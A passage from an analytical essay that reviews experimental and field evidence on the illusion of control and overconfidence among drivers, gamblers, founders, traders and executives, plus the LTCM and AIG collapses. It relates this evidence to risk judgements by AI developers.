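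This is the right kind of experiment, but the result is fragile. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures: how closely to follow another car, when to overtake, and how small a gap in traffic to pull into. If the four measures were independent and the instructions had no effect, at least one would come out significant about 19 per cent of the time. The difference in speed could also reflect habit, since people may be used to choosing a speed as drivers and tolerating one as passengers. Drivers could be comfortable with a speed because it looks safer to them, or because it looks just as dangerous but they mind less. Only the first explanation matches the mechanism in the hypothesis.

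Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, used similar videos and found that drivers who like being in control intended to drive faster and pull out into smaller gaps. This fits the idea that a sense of control makes people accept more risk, but the study compared people who already differed in how much they like control, and those who like it more may also like speed.

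Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018) found the opposite effect on a real track in *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*. A driver first took participants round two bends at fixed speeds of 40 to 55 miles an hour, and they pressed a pedal if they wanted to slow down. The same participants then used a pair of gaming pedals to find the highest speed at which they felt comfortable. The pedals sent beeps to the earphone of the driver, who sped up or slowed down accordingly. The 25 people in the analysis chose slower speeds when they controlled the speed than they had accepted as passengers.

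There are reasons to discount this as well. Tolerating a speed for one bend is a different task from searching for one's limit, and participants controlled the speed but did not steer. Dow and colleagues also excluded three of the original 28 participants because these three had held the accelerator down for at least one whole trial. The exclusion was sensible, since the track's safety limit had set their speed, but it removed the people who took the most risk when they were in control.

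Even a clear result in the other direction would not have proved an illusion of control. A driver who can brake the moment something looks wrong is safer at 50 miles an hour than one who can't, and can reasonably go faster. To show that people accept too much risk, an experimenter has to give them control that is useless, or at least less useful than it seems.

### Losing control before a gamble

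Other experimenters took control away from people and then offered them an unrelated gamble. In *Spillover Effects of Loss of Control on Risky Decision-Making* (Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), students watched a circle jump around a ring and earned money by predicting where it would appear next. After four easy patterns, half of them got four more easy ones and half got increasingly hard ones. In a pilot with 42 students, those with the hard patterns rated their control at 3.13 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.11 for the others.

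The gamble used a wheel with 23 sectors, one of which was bad. Students could pick as many sectors as they liked and won 10 cents for each, but won nothing if they picked the bad one.

Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior*, used the same prediction game but reduced control in a different way. The patterns stayed easy, but the computer shifted the students' clicks, at first by a few degrees and eventually by up to 90. In a pilot with 44 students, this lowered ratings of control to 0.84, again compared with 4.11. Afterwards the students played three versions of the wheel.

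| How students lost control | Sample | Measure | Kept control | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder patterns | 50 in Germany | Rated risk of someone else's gamble (0 to 10) | 2.52 | 3.84 |
| Harder patterns | 47 in Germany | Sectors chosen out of 23 | 11.83 | 9.62 |
| Clicks moved by the computer | 84 in Germany | Share of sectors chosen | 40% | 44% |
| Clicks moved by the computer | 125 in China | Share of sectors chosen | 35% | 38% |

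Only the difference in the second row, about 0.57 standard deviations, is significant by the usual two-sided test. It fits the idea that feeling less in control makes people more cautious. But the moved clicks lowered the sense of control more than three times as much as the hard patterns did, and students then took slightly more risk, if their behaviour changed at all. If risk-taking depended only on how much control people felt, the moved clicks should have made them even more cautious. Beisswingert and colleagues explain the increase by anger. The German students whose clicks were moved rated their anger at 2.23 out of 4, compared with 0.80 for the others, and angrier students took more risk. This explanation is plausible, since a faulty computer is annoying and a hard puzzle mostly makes people doubt themselves, but nobody varied anger separately.

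Beisswingert and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rivers and Arvai that also made people more cautious. People played seven rounds of a gambling game rigged so that some of them nearly always lost, and the losers then took less risk in a lottery. But the money was imaginary, and the experimenters didn't measure how much control anybody felt.

Only the first row of the table is about perceived risk. Students who had lost control rated another person's gamble as riskier, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 25 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence either way on whether control changes how risky something looks. Different students rated the gamble and chose sectors, so the study also can't show that those who chose cautiously did so because they saw more risk.

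It is also worth asking which group chose better. A student who picks k sectors can expect to win

10k × (23 − k)/23 cents.

Expected winnings are highest at 11 or 12 sectors, at about 57 cents. Students who had kept control chose almost exactly that number of sectors on average. Going from 12 sectors to 10 cuts the chance of winning nothing from 52 per cent to 43 and lowers expected winnings by only about one cent, so the students who had lost control gave up very little by being careful. Neither group was reckless. The experiment shows that a sense of control can change how much risk people take, but not that people who feel in control take too much.

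### Staying in when the rewards fade

In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) asked 70 adults to try to switch on a light bulb by pressing one of two buttons. The buttons had no effect, and the bulb came on in 30, 50 or 70 per cent of trials, depending on the group. People who saw it come on more often thought they had more control. Everyone then played for money, with the bulb now coming on half the time and the prize shrinking from 10 cents to 1. They could stop at any time, and the game ended after 200 trials. The 70 per cent group played 169 trials on average, the 50 per cent group 159, and the 30 per cent group 148. People played about 12 more trials for every 10 points of control they reported on a 100-point scale.

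Continuing was not a mistake in this game, because players lost only time by it. In a second experiment, 99 men first saw the bulb come on in either 25 or 75 per cent of trials. They then paid 2 cents a round to compete against an invented opponent. Their own bulb came on half the time, while the opponent's rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent. If the two bulbs were independent, a man's chance of winning a round fell from 25 to 10 per cent, and his chance of losing rose from 25 to 40 per cent. The men who had seen the bulb come on often stayed in for about 18 rounds longer than the others and finished with about 40 cents less, although the difference in money was not quite significant.

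These experiments come closer than the driving or wheel experiments to showing that an illusion of control leads people into bad decisions. But a bulb that lights up often teaches people both that their buttons seem to work and that the bulb comes on a lot. Someone who believed only that the bulb comes on a lot would also expect to win and stay longer. Ratings of control statistically explained most of the effect in the first experiment but none of it in the second. The first experiment's result also depends heavily on the 22 of 70 people who stopped early, since the other 48 played all 200 trials.

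The men in the second experiment could also bet up to 5 cents on each round. Seeing the bulb come on more often early on kept them playing longer but did not make them bet more per round. If developers behave similarly, an early run of good results might make them reluctant to stop a programme that is going badly, even if no single step looks rash.

### Algorithms that people can adjust

The earlier tasks involved control over a game, whereas *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) examined control over a forecasting algorithm. People often refuse to use such an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose whether to rely on their own or on those of an algorithm built by experts. Some could modify the algorithm's forecasts if they chose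 it, while others had to use them unchanged.

Dietvorst and colleagues report that people were considerably more likely to choose an algorithm they knew to be imperfect when they could modify it. This was true even when the experimenters severely restricted how much people could change.

Participants in these experiments performed better when they could modify the algorithm, because it forecast better than they did and being able to adjust it persuaded them to use it. But the chance to adjust a bad algorithm would presumably have reassured them just as much. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent work with less supervision might likewise feel better about it because someone can override the agent, even if that person will see only a small fraction of what it does. It is less clear whether a feeling of control is what reassured participants in the experiments. They may have thought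 they could correct the algorithm's worst errors, which would be a belief about accuracy, and the main result concerns which forecasts they chose, not how risky the choice seemed.

### When the harm falls on other people

Participants in the money experiments could lose a few euros at most, and the losses were their own. People who only imagined driving risked nothing, and the people in Dow's van risked some discomfort under a speed limit set by the experimenters. A developer deciding how widely to release a model can harm people who have no say in the decision, and may never find out about some of the harm.

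One survey did cover harm to others. In *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, people were more optimistic about not infecting others than about not catching the virus, by 9.8 points on the survey's optimism score, and least optimistic about avoiding severe symptoms. The paper suggests that control explains these differences, because people can keep their distance from others but can't choose how their immune system responds.

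Part of the difference could be arithmetic, because a person must catch the virus before they can pass it on. Someone who thinks they are 20 per cent less likely than others to catch it, and 20 per cent less likely to pass it on if they do, should think they are 36 per cent less likely to infect anyone. People may also dislike thinking of themselves as a danger to others. Either way, the result gives no reason to expect people to judge risk more clearly when the harm falls on someone else.

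The experiments are even weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept on behalf of others. Drivers who speed endanger themselves, which gives them a reason to slow down that a developer has only in part. But guilt and the fear of being sued may make people more careful with other people's lives than with their own money. Higher stakes reduced the illusion of control in Dunn and Wilson's experiment, but the participants were playing for themselves. An experiment closer to a developer's position would let one person decide how far to go while another bears the losses, and would give some of the deciders a safeguard that does less than it appears to. If the deciders with the safeguard went further than those without it, and also rated the danger to the other person as lower, that would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than any result with a light bulb or a wheel.

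## Measured overconfidence among founders, executives and traders

Founders, executives and traders have more at stake than the few euros in most laboratory games, and they have some real influence over the results. Some have also made forecasts that researchers could later compare with what happened.

Most of this research measures overconfidence, which takes three forms. Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chances too highly, overplacement is ranking oneself too highly against others, and overprecision is being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. Don Moore and Paul Healy, who drew these distinctions in 2008, count overrating one's "level of control" as a kind of overestimation. An illusion of control is therefore a form of overconfidence, but people can be overconfident for other reasons. For example, a shopkeeper may be too sure of success because they overrate the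 shop's location.

### What new owners thought of their chances

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly in retail and services. The owners rated the odds of success from 0 to 10 chances in 10. For their own business, the average was 8.1, with 81 per cent giving 7 or better and 33 per cent giving 10. For "any business like yours", the average was 5.9, with 39 per cent giving 7 or better.

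Studies at the time suggested that 29 to 50 per cent of firms lasted five years without closing or changing hands. By that standard, the owners were somewhat too optimistic about similar businesses and far too optimistic about their own.

But the survey only reached firms that were still open, and the median owner had been in business for a year, so it missed the quickest failures. If half of the closures in the first two years happen in the first, then on the lowest closure rates (34 per cent after two years and 50 per cent after five), 83 per cent of firms survive the first year. Of those, 60 per cent reach the fifth, which is almost exactly what the owners said about similar businesses. On the highest rates, the figure is 39 per cent. So the owners may have been right about businesses like theirs, but the 81 per cent they gave themselves was still at least 20 points too high. The survey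 also didn't define success. An owner might well call selling at a profit after three years a success, but it would count as a closure in the statistics.

Of the owners, 68 per cent rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, and 5 per cent rated them below. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because most businesses can be better than average if a few are very bad. If three quarters of businesses have a 70 per cent chance of success and the rest have a 20 per cent chance, the average is 57.5 per cent and three quarters are above it. The gap between the owners' average rating of their own chances, 8.1, and their average rating for similar businesses, 5.9, is stronger evidence. The two averages should be equal unless the owners surveyed really were better than others in their trade.

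Owners' confidence in their businesses had little to do with how well prepared they were. One would expect a stronger link if owners were drawing on knowledge of their businesses that the statistics leave out. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital. Together these explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. Owners with a college education or business experience did rate themselves a little further above their peers, but the nine characteristics explained only 2 per cent of the variation in that gap. If owners had private information, it had little to do with their preparation.

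Cooper and colleagues suggest control as one explanation for the owners' optimism, since entrepreneurs often believe that they control their own destinies. Their other explanation is that people exaggerate the appeal of an option once they have chosen it. The owners had already invested their money, and the median owner was working 60 hours a week or more, so their optimism may have resulted from the decision rather than caused it. Owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were just as optimistic as those who had only just started, so either they had learned little from running a business or the owners who had learned more had already closed theirs.

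### Forecasts made before opening

In a 2010 study, Gavin Cassar used a panel of 386 Americans who were trying to start a business. On average, they gave their business an 81 per cent chance of operating in the future. Five years after the first interview, 185 of the businesses (48 per cent) were operating, 29 had opened and closed, 168 had been abandoned before opening, and four founders were still trying. Cassar took the 33-point difference between the founders' average estimate and the actual rate as a measure of overoptimism. Relief at having opened can't explain the founders' optimism, because none of them had opened when they gave their estimates.

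Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, argue that fully rational founders could have produced the same figures. In their model, a founder looks into an idea, gets good or bad news about it, and opens only after good news. Let s be the chance of success before any news and q the chance that the news is right. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | good news) = qs / [qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)].

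With s = 0.585 and q = 0.819, the model reproduces the outcomes of Cassar's 386 founders, of whom 214 opened a business and 185 were still operating at the end. In the model, good news raises a founder's chance of success from 59 to 86 per cent, and bad news lowers it to 24 per cent. A founder who had already received good news by the first interview would have been right to estimate 86 per cent, so Chwolka and Raith see no proof of overoptimism in an average estimate of 81 per cent.

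The model shows why a founder may rightly be more confident than an outsider, but I don't think it can remove the gap.

If forecasts are accurate on average, people who give themselves an 86 per cent chance of success should succeed 86 per cent of the time. Even if all 386 founders had received good news before the interview, about 334 of them should have been operating five years later, but only 185 were. Private information can justify some founders' greater confidence, but not an average forecast above the whole group's success rate.

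The founders have two stronger defences. A recession could have hurt them all at once. They may also have answered as if asked about their chances after opening, and 86 per cent of the businesses that did open were still operating. In that case, they were right about their firms and wrong only about whether they would open, which is a less harmful mistake. However, Chwolka and Raith note that the more successful founders were probably more likely to stay in the panel, which would make the true gap larger than 33 points.

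Founders can also be too optimistic when people in general are not. Suppose 100 people consider opening the same kind of café, which has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Half of them think the chance is 30 per cent and half think it is 70, so on average they are right. If only the more optimistic half go ahead, all 50 founders will overestimate their chances by 20 percentage points. Their error comes from who chose to go ahead, not from founding a café or being in charge of one. A founder could correct for this by asking people who considered the same idea and turned it down.

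Overconfidence could make people more likely to start a business even if the typical founder is not overconfident. If 10 per cent of people are overconfident, and 20 per cent of them start a business compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, then only about 18 per cent of founders are overconfident.

### Betting on one's own skill

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested in 1999 whether overconfidence draws people into crowded markets. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, describe the game. Each player has $10 and can either keep it or enter a market with room for c firms, where c is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The top c entrants share $50, with more for the higher ranks, so that with room for four they win $20, $15, $10 and $5. Every other entrant loses $10. If E people enter and E is at least c, they earn between them

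50 − 10(E − c) dollars,

which falls to zero when five more people enter than the market has room for. In half of the rounds chance decides the ranking, and in the other half a quiz or a set of puzzles does. Players don't learn their rank until the end.

Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Entry was highest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers seemed to forget that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good at quizzes. Players' forecasts of how many people would enter suggested that they expected to beat the other entrants and had not simply underestimated how many others would enter.

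Danková and Servátka could not reproduce this. Six of the eight original sessions had included only men, so they repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women. They found only very weak evidence that people entered more often when skill mattered. People who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often, because the women among them did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events and reasonably stayed out. In a second experiment, which used sums instead of a quiz, neither skill nor volunteering affected entry. The original result may still hold for men competing at something they know well, but it does not hold generally for people betting on their own skill.

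High failure rates are also compatible with accurate beliefs, as Camerer and Lovallo recognised. A founder who gains V if the business works and loses L if it fails does well on average to start whenever

sV > (1 − s)L.

The median owner in Cooper's survey had invested a little over $20,000. If an owner can lose only that amount and would gain $100,000 from success, starting the business has a positive expected return at any chance of success above 17 per cent. Most such businesses could therefore fail even if every decision to start one was sound. This explains why people start businesses, but not why a third of the owners called success certain, since people can take a gamble without expecting to win.

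The form of overconfidence matters too. In *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) combined 62 studies and found that the effects of overestimation, overplacement and overprecision vary across the phases of starting and running a business. In experiments by Cain and colleagues (2015), overplacement drew people into a market more than overestimation did. The effect of overprecision on founding remains unclear. Koellinger and colleagues (2007) used surveys from 18 countries and found that self-confidence strongly predicted starting a business but was associated with a lower chance of survival. Countries differ in much besides confidence, so that result is suggestive at best.

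Chwolka and Raith's model implies that confidence in one's own information can even hold people back. Suppose a launch gains 30 if it goes well and loses 20 if it goes badly, and the odds are even, so launching is worth 5 on average. A test that is right 55 per cent of the time should not change the decision, because after a bad result the chance of success is still 45 per cent and launching is still worth 2.5. Someone who thinks the test is right 80 per cent of the time would put the chance of success at 20 per cent and cancel. If they had expected launching to lose on average before the test, the same overconfidence could have led them to launch after a good result. An AI developer that trusts its safety tests too much might therefore be too quick to launch or to hold back, depending on what it would have done without them.

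### Founders and managers on control

None of the forecasts above shows why people expected to succeed. The survey of business students by Simon and colleagues, which linked the illusion of control to lower perceived risk, came closer to an explanation. They wanted to know why entrepreneurs do risky things, since earlier research had found them no more willing than other people to take risks knowingly. Students who drew firm conclusions from a small sample also saw less risk. This may be as relevant to AI as the illusion of control, because a company that has had three uneventful launches is also judging from a small sample.

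Kannadhasan, Aramvalarthan and Pavan Kumar (2014) did a similar study with 136 postgraduates, who discussed a business school case and then answered questions about starting a venture. The illusion of control was related to the decision partly through perceived risk and partly directly. If the direct link is real, people who feel in control go ahead more readily even when they see the same risk, perhaps because they enjoy running things. Correcting their risk estimates would then remove only some of the effect. But this study has the same limits as Simon's.

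Control seems to be a large part of how practicing managers think about risk. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira reviewed studies of executives and concluded that executives distinguish sharply between gambling, which means accepting odds fixed by someone else, and taking risks, where they expect to improve the odds with skill and information. In his later book *Risk Taking*, based on a survey of about 700 managers, Shapira also finds that managers' need to keep control shapes the risks they take.

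This attitude is often sensible, because a manager who can cancel a project halfway, or hire someone to fix it, faces better odds than a gambler. It becomes an illusion only when the manager expects the fixes to work better than they do, and March and Shapira did not measure how well the fixes worked.

March and Shapira also found that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of how likely outcomes are, and that performance targets strongly affect what they do. This is a problem for the hypothesis about AI developers, which assumes that risk estimates affect decisions. If the people in charge pay little attention to probabilities, lowering the estimate from 20 per cent to 10 may not change what they decide, and neither may correcting it. A launch date may influence a developer close to it more than the risk estimate does.

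### Traders and the keys that did nothing

Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues directly measured the illusion of control in 107 traders in four organisations, and reported the results in *Trading on illusions* (2003). According to the finance blog Daily Speculations, the traders watched a line on a chart move up or down every half-second for 50 seconds, after being told that pressing the Z, X or C key might affect it. They then rated how much influence they had had. The keys had no effect, which some traders realised, but others were convinced that they had been in full control.

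Traders who claimed more control tended to earn less and get lower ratings from their managers. This is the best evidence that an illusion of control goes with worse decisions at work, because the researchers knew the actual control was zero and the performance measures came from the traders' real jobs.

But as in the lottery and coin-toss experiments, any error counts as an illusion of control, so traders who are bad at reading noisy charts will tend to score high, and they will probably also trade badly. The task may therefore have identified people who judge evidence poorly in general, rather than people who especially want to feel in charge. A version in which the keys worked most of the time would help distinguish the two explanations, since poor judges of evidence should then underestimate their control.

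Survivorship matters here too, but probably in the other direction. Banks dismiss traders who lose too much, so those with the strongest illusions and the worst results may have left before the study. Their absence would make the link between illusion and performance look weaker than it was.

According to the Mail & Guardian, a London Business School team that interviewed London staff at four leading investment banks found that traders took no more risks than people in other professions, and were more cautious than the general population with their own money, health and careers. If a trader is cautious in personal decisions but takes large risks with a bank's capital, the reason may be that the bank bears the loss.

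### Winning streaks and long experience

Itzhak Ben-David, Justin Birru and Viktor Prokopenya found that ordinary people who trade currencies online also made larger trades after a winning week than after a losing one, even though past profits did not predict future ones. Even a tiny profit and a tiny loss had quite different effects, so it is unlikely that people traded more only because they had more money. The effect was stronger among novices. Ben-David and colleagues think the traders mistook luck for skill. That fits the results, but nobody asked the traders how much control they felt, and winning may simply have put them in a good mood.

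Oberlechner and Osler (2009), in *Overconfidence in Currency Markets*, surveyed currency dealers in North America and found that they underestimated uncertainty and overrated their own abilities. Dealers who were older, had traded longer or held a higher rank were no less overconfident than the rest, even though dealers trade every day and their bonuses, usually above $100,000 and often above $1 million, depend largely on their own profits.

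The survey compared different people at one time rather than following them through their careers. Dealers might become more modest with experience while the least confident quit, leaving the average unchanged. Success could also make people overconfident, and the senior ranks could fill with people who have had a run of good results.

Oberlechner and Osler list several ways in which overconfidence could benefit traders. Overconfident traders may underestimate risk, buy riskier assets and collect the higher average return. They may persist after losses that would drive others out, and persuade people that they have abilities they lack by believing in those abilities themselves. One trading manager told them that without that much self-confidence "you are not going to be a good trader". If so, a trader who corrected the error might do worse. The same overconfidence may not benefit the bank,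 or anyone else who would have to cover a large loss.

Practice reduces overconfidence in some fields. Professional weather forecasters and champion bridge players show little or none, as Oberlechner and Osler acknowledge. Both get quick, clear results on many similar predictions. Currency dealers also get quick results, but currency prices move almost at random, so a good week is weak evidence of a dealer's skill. AI developers get feedback like the forecasters' only on common failures.

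### Executives' forecasts and their firms' results

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked the finance chiefs of large American companies for a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites their finding that the ranges contained the actual return only 33 per cent of the time. If the middle estimates were about right and returns follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been roughly three times as wide.

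A single crash surprises all the finance chiefs who forecast the market that year, so thousands of forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. Still, the gap between 80 and 33 per cent is large. It is evidence of overprecision rather than an illusion of control, since finance chiefs do not believe they control the stock market. Similarly, if an executive at an AI company is 80 per cent sure that a new release will cause between two and six serious incidents, that range is probably too narrow, even if the executive judges the safeguards realistically.

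It is unclear whether overconfident chief executives harm their firms. Burkhard and colleagues, in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), combined 199 studies and disputed the conventional belief that such overconfidence is harmful. Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues, in *Governance beyond borders* (2025), combined 116 results from around the world and found that the relation between executives' overconfidence and firm performance depends significantly on the country, including its corporate governance, how effective its boards are and how well it protects shareholders. Boards and shareholders may be stopping overconfident executives' worst ideas and letting the good ones through, but countries differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

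Overconfidence is hard to measure in chief executives because researchers can seldom test them, so they often infer it from behaviour. In 2005, for example, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked at executives who kept stock options in their own company when most people would have cashed them in. An executive might do that out of overconfidence or because the company has good prospects, and good prospects would make overconfidence look profitable. Firm performance also leaves out harm to people who are neither owners nor customers, so a bold executive could be good for shareholders and still misjudge the danger to everyone else.

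### What carries over to the heads of AI companies

None of these studies included the head of an AI company. The sizes of the errors don't apply to AI companies, because a shop owner usually judges the business alone, while the head of an AI company has staff who test the models and a board that can object. The ways overconfident people come to be in charge apply better to AI companies.

The café example also works with AI developers. Suppose twenty teams are considering building a powerful system, and each would have an 80 per cent chance of keeping it under control. Ten teams think the chance is 70 per cent and ten think it is 90. If teams start only when they believe the chance is at least 85 per cent, the ten that start all put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent, when it is really 20. If fear of rivals leads every team to accept 65 per cent instead, all twenty start, and their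 average estimate is correct. Competition would then increase the number of teams that start but reduce their average overconfidence. This also means that a developer who openly rates the danger as high, as some do, probably didn't start because of unusual optimism about it.

Such a developer may still be unusually optimistic about itself. The owners in Cooper's study were roughly realistic about similar businesses but much too hopeful about their own. Someone who founds an AI company because the others seem careless could make the same mistake about their own company's safeguards.

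Leaders are also selected for past success. The current heads of leading AI companies bet that more computing power would produce more capable models, and they were right. Unlike a currency trader's lucky week, this success is evidence of good judgment about capability. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge the harm such models do, because nobody became head of an AI company by forecasting harm accurately.

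Boldness probably benefits AI founders too, since investors and recruits presumably prefer a founder who expects to succeed. Founders' public confidence is therefore a poor guide to what they believe. Their own losses are also limited. In the earlier example, a founder who could gain $100,000 or lose $20,000 would gain on average by starting if the chance of success was above 17 per cent. If failure also cost other people $480,000, starting would benefit everyone combined, on average, only if the chance was above 83 per cent. A founder who correctly estimated the chance at 50 per cent would still go ahead, so better forecasting, which a field study of entrepreneurs in Utah tried to teach, would not change the decision.

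Researchers could measure one kind of overconfidence among the heads of leading AI companies without waiting for a disaster. They could ask each head, in private, for the chance of a serious incident at their own company in the next year and for the average chance at the others. If everyone judged correctly, the two sets of answers would have the same average, because every company counts equally in both. If the heads gave their own companies 2 per cent on average and the others 10, they could not all be right, whatever the true risk is. Researchers couldn't tell from the answers which heads were wrong, or whether an illusion of control was the reason.

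## Case histories of firms that collapsed through leverage

A firm that borrows heavily can lose all its capital through a small mistake. Capital is what the owners would have left if the firm sold everything and repaid its debts, and leverage is the value of the firm's assets divided by its capital. Managers choose how much to borrow, as an AI developer chooses how many copies of a model to run, and either choice multiplies the gains or losses that follow. Inquiries into three collapses recorded what the people in charge believed beforehand, so we can look for signs that they overestimated their control.

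### How leverage works

Suppose a firm buys assets worth 100 with 4 of its own capital and 96 of borrowed money. Its leverage is 25 to 1. If the assets gain 2 per cent, the firm makes 50 per cent on its own money, which is why firms borrow. If the assets lose 2 per cent, the firm has 98 in assets and still owes 96, so its capital has halved to 2 and its leverage has risen to 49 to 1 without anyone at the firm deciding to raise it.

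With capital of 2, the firm can hold only 50 in assets at 25 to 1. To get back there, it must sell 48 of the 98 it has left and repay debt with the money. More generally, a firm that starts with leverage L and loses an amount x can restore its original leverage by selling

(L − 1)x,

which is 24 × 2 = 48 in this case. A firm with the same assets and leverage of 5 would have to sell only 8 after the same loss.

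A large sale can push prices down further, especially if the firm holds a large share of the asset or other firms are selling too. If prices fall by another 1 per cent before the firm has sold anything, its capital drops to about 1 and the amount it must sell rises from 48 to more than 71. A further fall of 1.1 per cent would wipe out the remaining capital.

A firm can choose its leverage in calm markets, but in a crisis market conditions determine it. Lenders usually hold collateral, meaning cash or assets that protect them if the borrower fails to pay, and when prices fall they can demand more of it (a margin call). The firm must then find cash at once, even if it is right that prices will recover. Managers who have often adjusted their leverage in quiet markets may have learned very little about whether they could do it in a panic.

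### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose founders included well-known financial economists. After fees, it earned about 40 per cent in both 1995 and 1996 and a little under 20 per cent in 1997.

At the end of 1997, LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions as large as before. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) points out that this raised the fund's leverage without any new trades. On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and suspended debt payments. Investors around the world rushed to move their money into safe assets, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month.

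The table shows the Working Group's figures for assets divided by its figures for capital. The last row assumes the same positions and losses, but with the $2.7 billion still in the fund.

| | Capital ($bn) | Assets ($bn) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, before the payout | 7.5 | 129 | 17 |
| End of 1997, after the payout | 4.8 | 129 | 27 |
| End of August 1998 | 2.3 | 125 | 54 |
| End of August 1998, without the payout | 5.0 | 125 | 25 |

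LTCM would have had to sell about half of its assets at the end of August to bring its leverage back to 27 to 1, when few people were buying. It lost more in September, and lenders demanded as much collateral as they could get. On 23 September, fourteen of the firms that had dealt with it agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund. At that price, the old owners' capital was worth roughly $400 million. If LTCM had kept the money it had returned to investors, it would have had about $3.1 billion left and might not have needed a rescue.

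Before the crisis, LTCM maintained that its fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the American stock market. Its models relied on the assumptions that different markets were unlikely to fall together and that the fund could reduce its positions quickly without losing much. Both assumptions failed in August. The second is a belief about control. The Working Group warns that traders can come to believe they can adjust their positions, then find they can't sell when buyers disappear.

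LTCM could hardly have known that Russia would default that summer. It is also partly with hindsight that we see the fund's positions in many countries as a single bet that unusually large gaps between the prices of safe and risky assets would shrink. But the managers did know how large their positions were. In a few futures markets, LTCM held well over 10 per cent of all outstanding contracts, and the managers could have seen at the time that such a position would be hard to sell quickly.

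LTCM's leverage ratio alone would have been little warning. The five largest American investment banks averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998, and about 80 per cent of LTCM's balance-sheet positions were in the government bonds of rich countries. The Working Group could not establish how much margin for error LTCM's managers had allowed, so the managers may have understood that the payout was risky but thought the remaining capital was enough.

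### AIG, 2008

The insurance company AIG took on leverage without having to borrow money. Its Financial Products division sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan goes unpaid. By the end of 2007, AIG had sold swaps covering $527 billion of debt, including about $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by mortgages and other loans. A CDO pools many debts and ranks its investors so that the lowest take the first losses. AIG mainly insured the top rank, which loses money only after all the lower ranks have been wiped out.

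AIG's managers thought they would almost certainly never have to pay out on the swaps. According to Lewis (2010), the company's chief risk officer, its model gave 99.85 per cent confidence of no loss, based on the worst economic conditions since the Second World War. Joseph Cassano, who ran the division, said in August 2007 that it was hard to see a scenario "within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG would lose one dollar on the swaps (quoted by the Lowy Institute).

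This confidence was about what AIG would lose if it held the contracts to the end. Many of the contracts also required AIG to post collateral before then if the insured CDOs fell in market value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Suppose a CDO worth 100 falls to 90, and the contract lets AIG ignore the first 8 of any fall while its own credit rating stays high. AIG must then post 2. If a downgrade removes the allowance, AIG must post 10, even though the CDO has not fallen any further.

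*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, says that these terms "didn't matter" during the boom and that the division made no provision for falls in market value. The commission attributed AIG's failure mainly to its sale of enormous numbers of swaps without putting up initial collateral, setting aside reserves or hedging (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011).

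*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) shows how quickly the collateral terms of AIG's CDO swaps came to matter. On Friday 12 September 2008, the buyers of the swaps were demanding $23.4 billion in collateral, of which AIG had posted $18.9 billion. On Monday all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, the demands jumped to $32.0 billion, and the shortfall grew from $4.5 billion to $12.4 billion. The government stepped in the next day and eventually made $182.3 billion in help available.

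In *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Cassano (2010) defended the original judgement by distinguishing real economic losses, which the division had not expected, from losses that existed only in the accounts. McDonald and Paulson checked the mortgage-related investments up to October 2014 and found that some had permanently lost part of their value, so the division's expectation was wrong even in the long run. Even if it had been correct, AIG would still have lacked the cash it needed in September 2008.

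Such a large fall in house prices looks more likely now than it did in 2005. But AIG didn't need hindsight to know the collateral terms, because it had agreed to them. It was also reminded that its rating could fall when it lost its top rating in spring 2005. That followed auditors' discovery that it had manipulated its earnings, which was unrelated to mortgages. AIG sold more than half of all its credit default swaps after its two downgrades that year.

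Around the end of 2005, AIG's Financial Products division decided to stop selling swaps on CDOs backed by risky mortgages, but its exposure kept growing. It completed deals already in progress, and the managers of some CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad mortgages of 2006 and 2007. The risk of contracts AIG had already signed could therefore rise without any decision by AIG.

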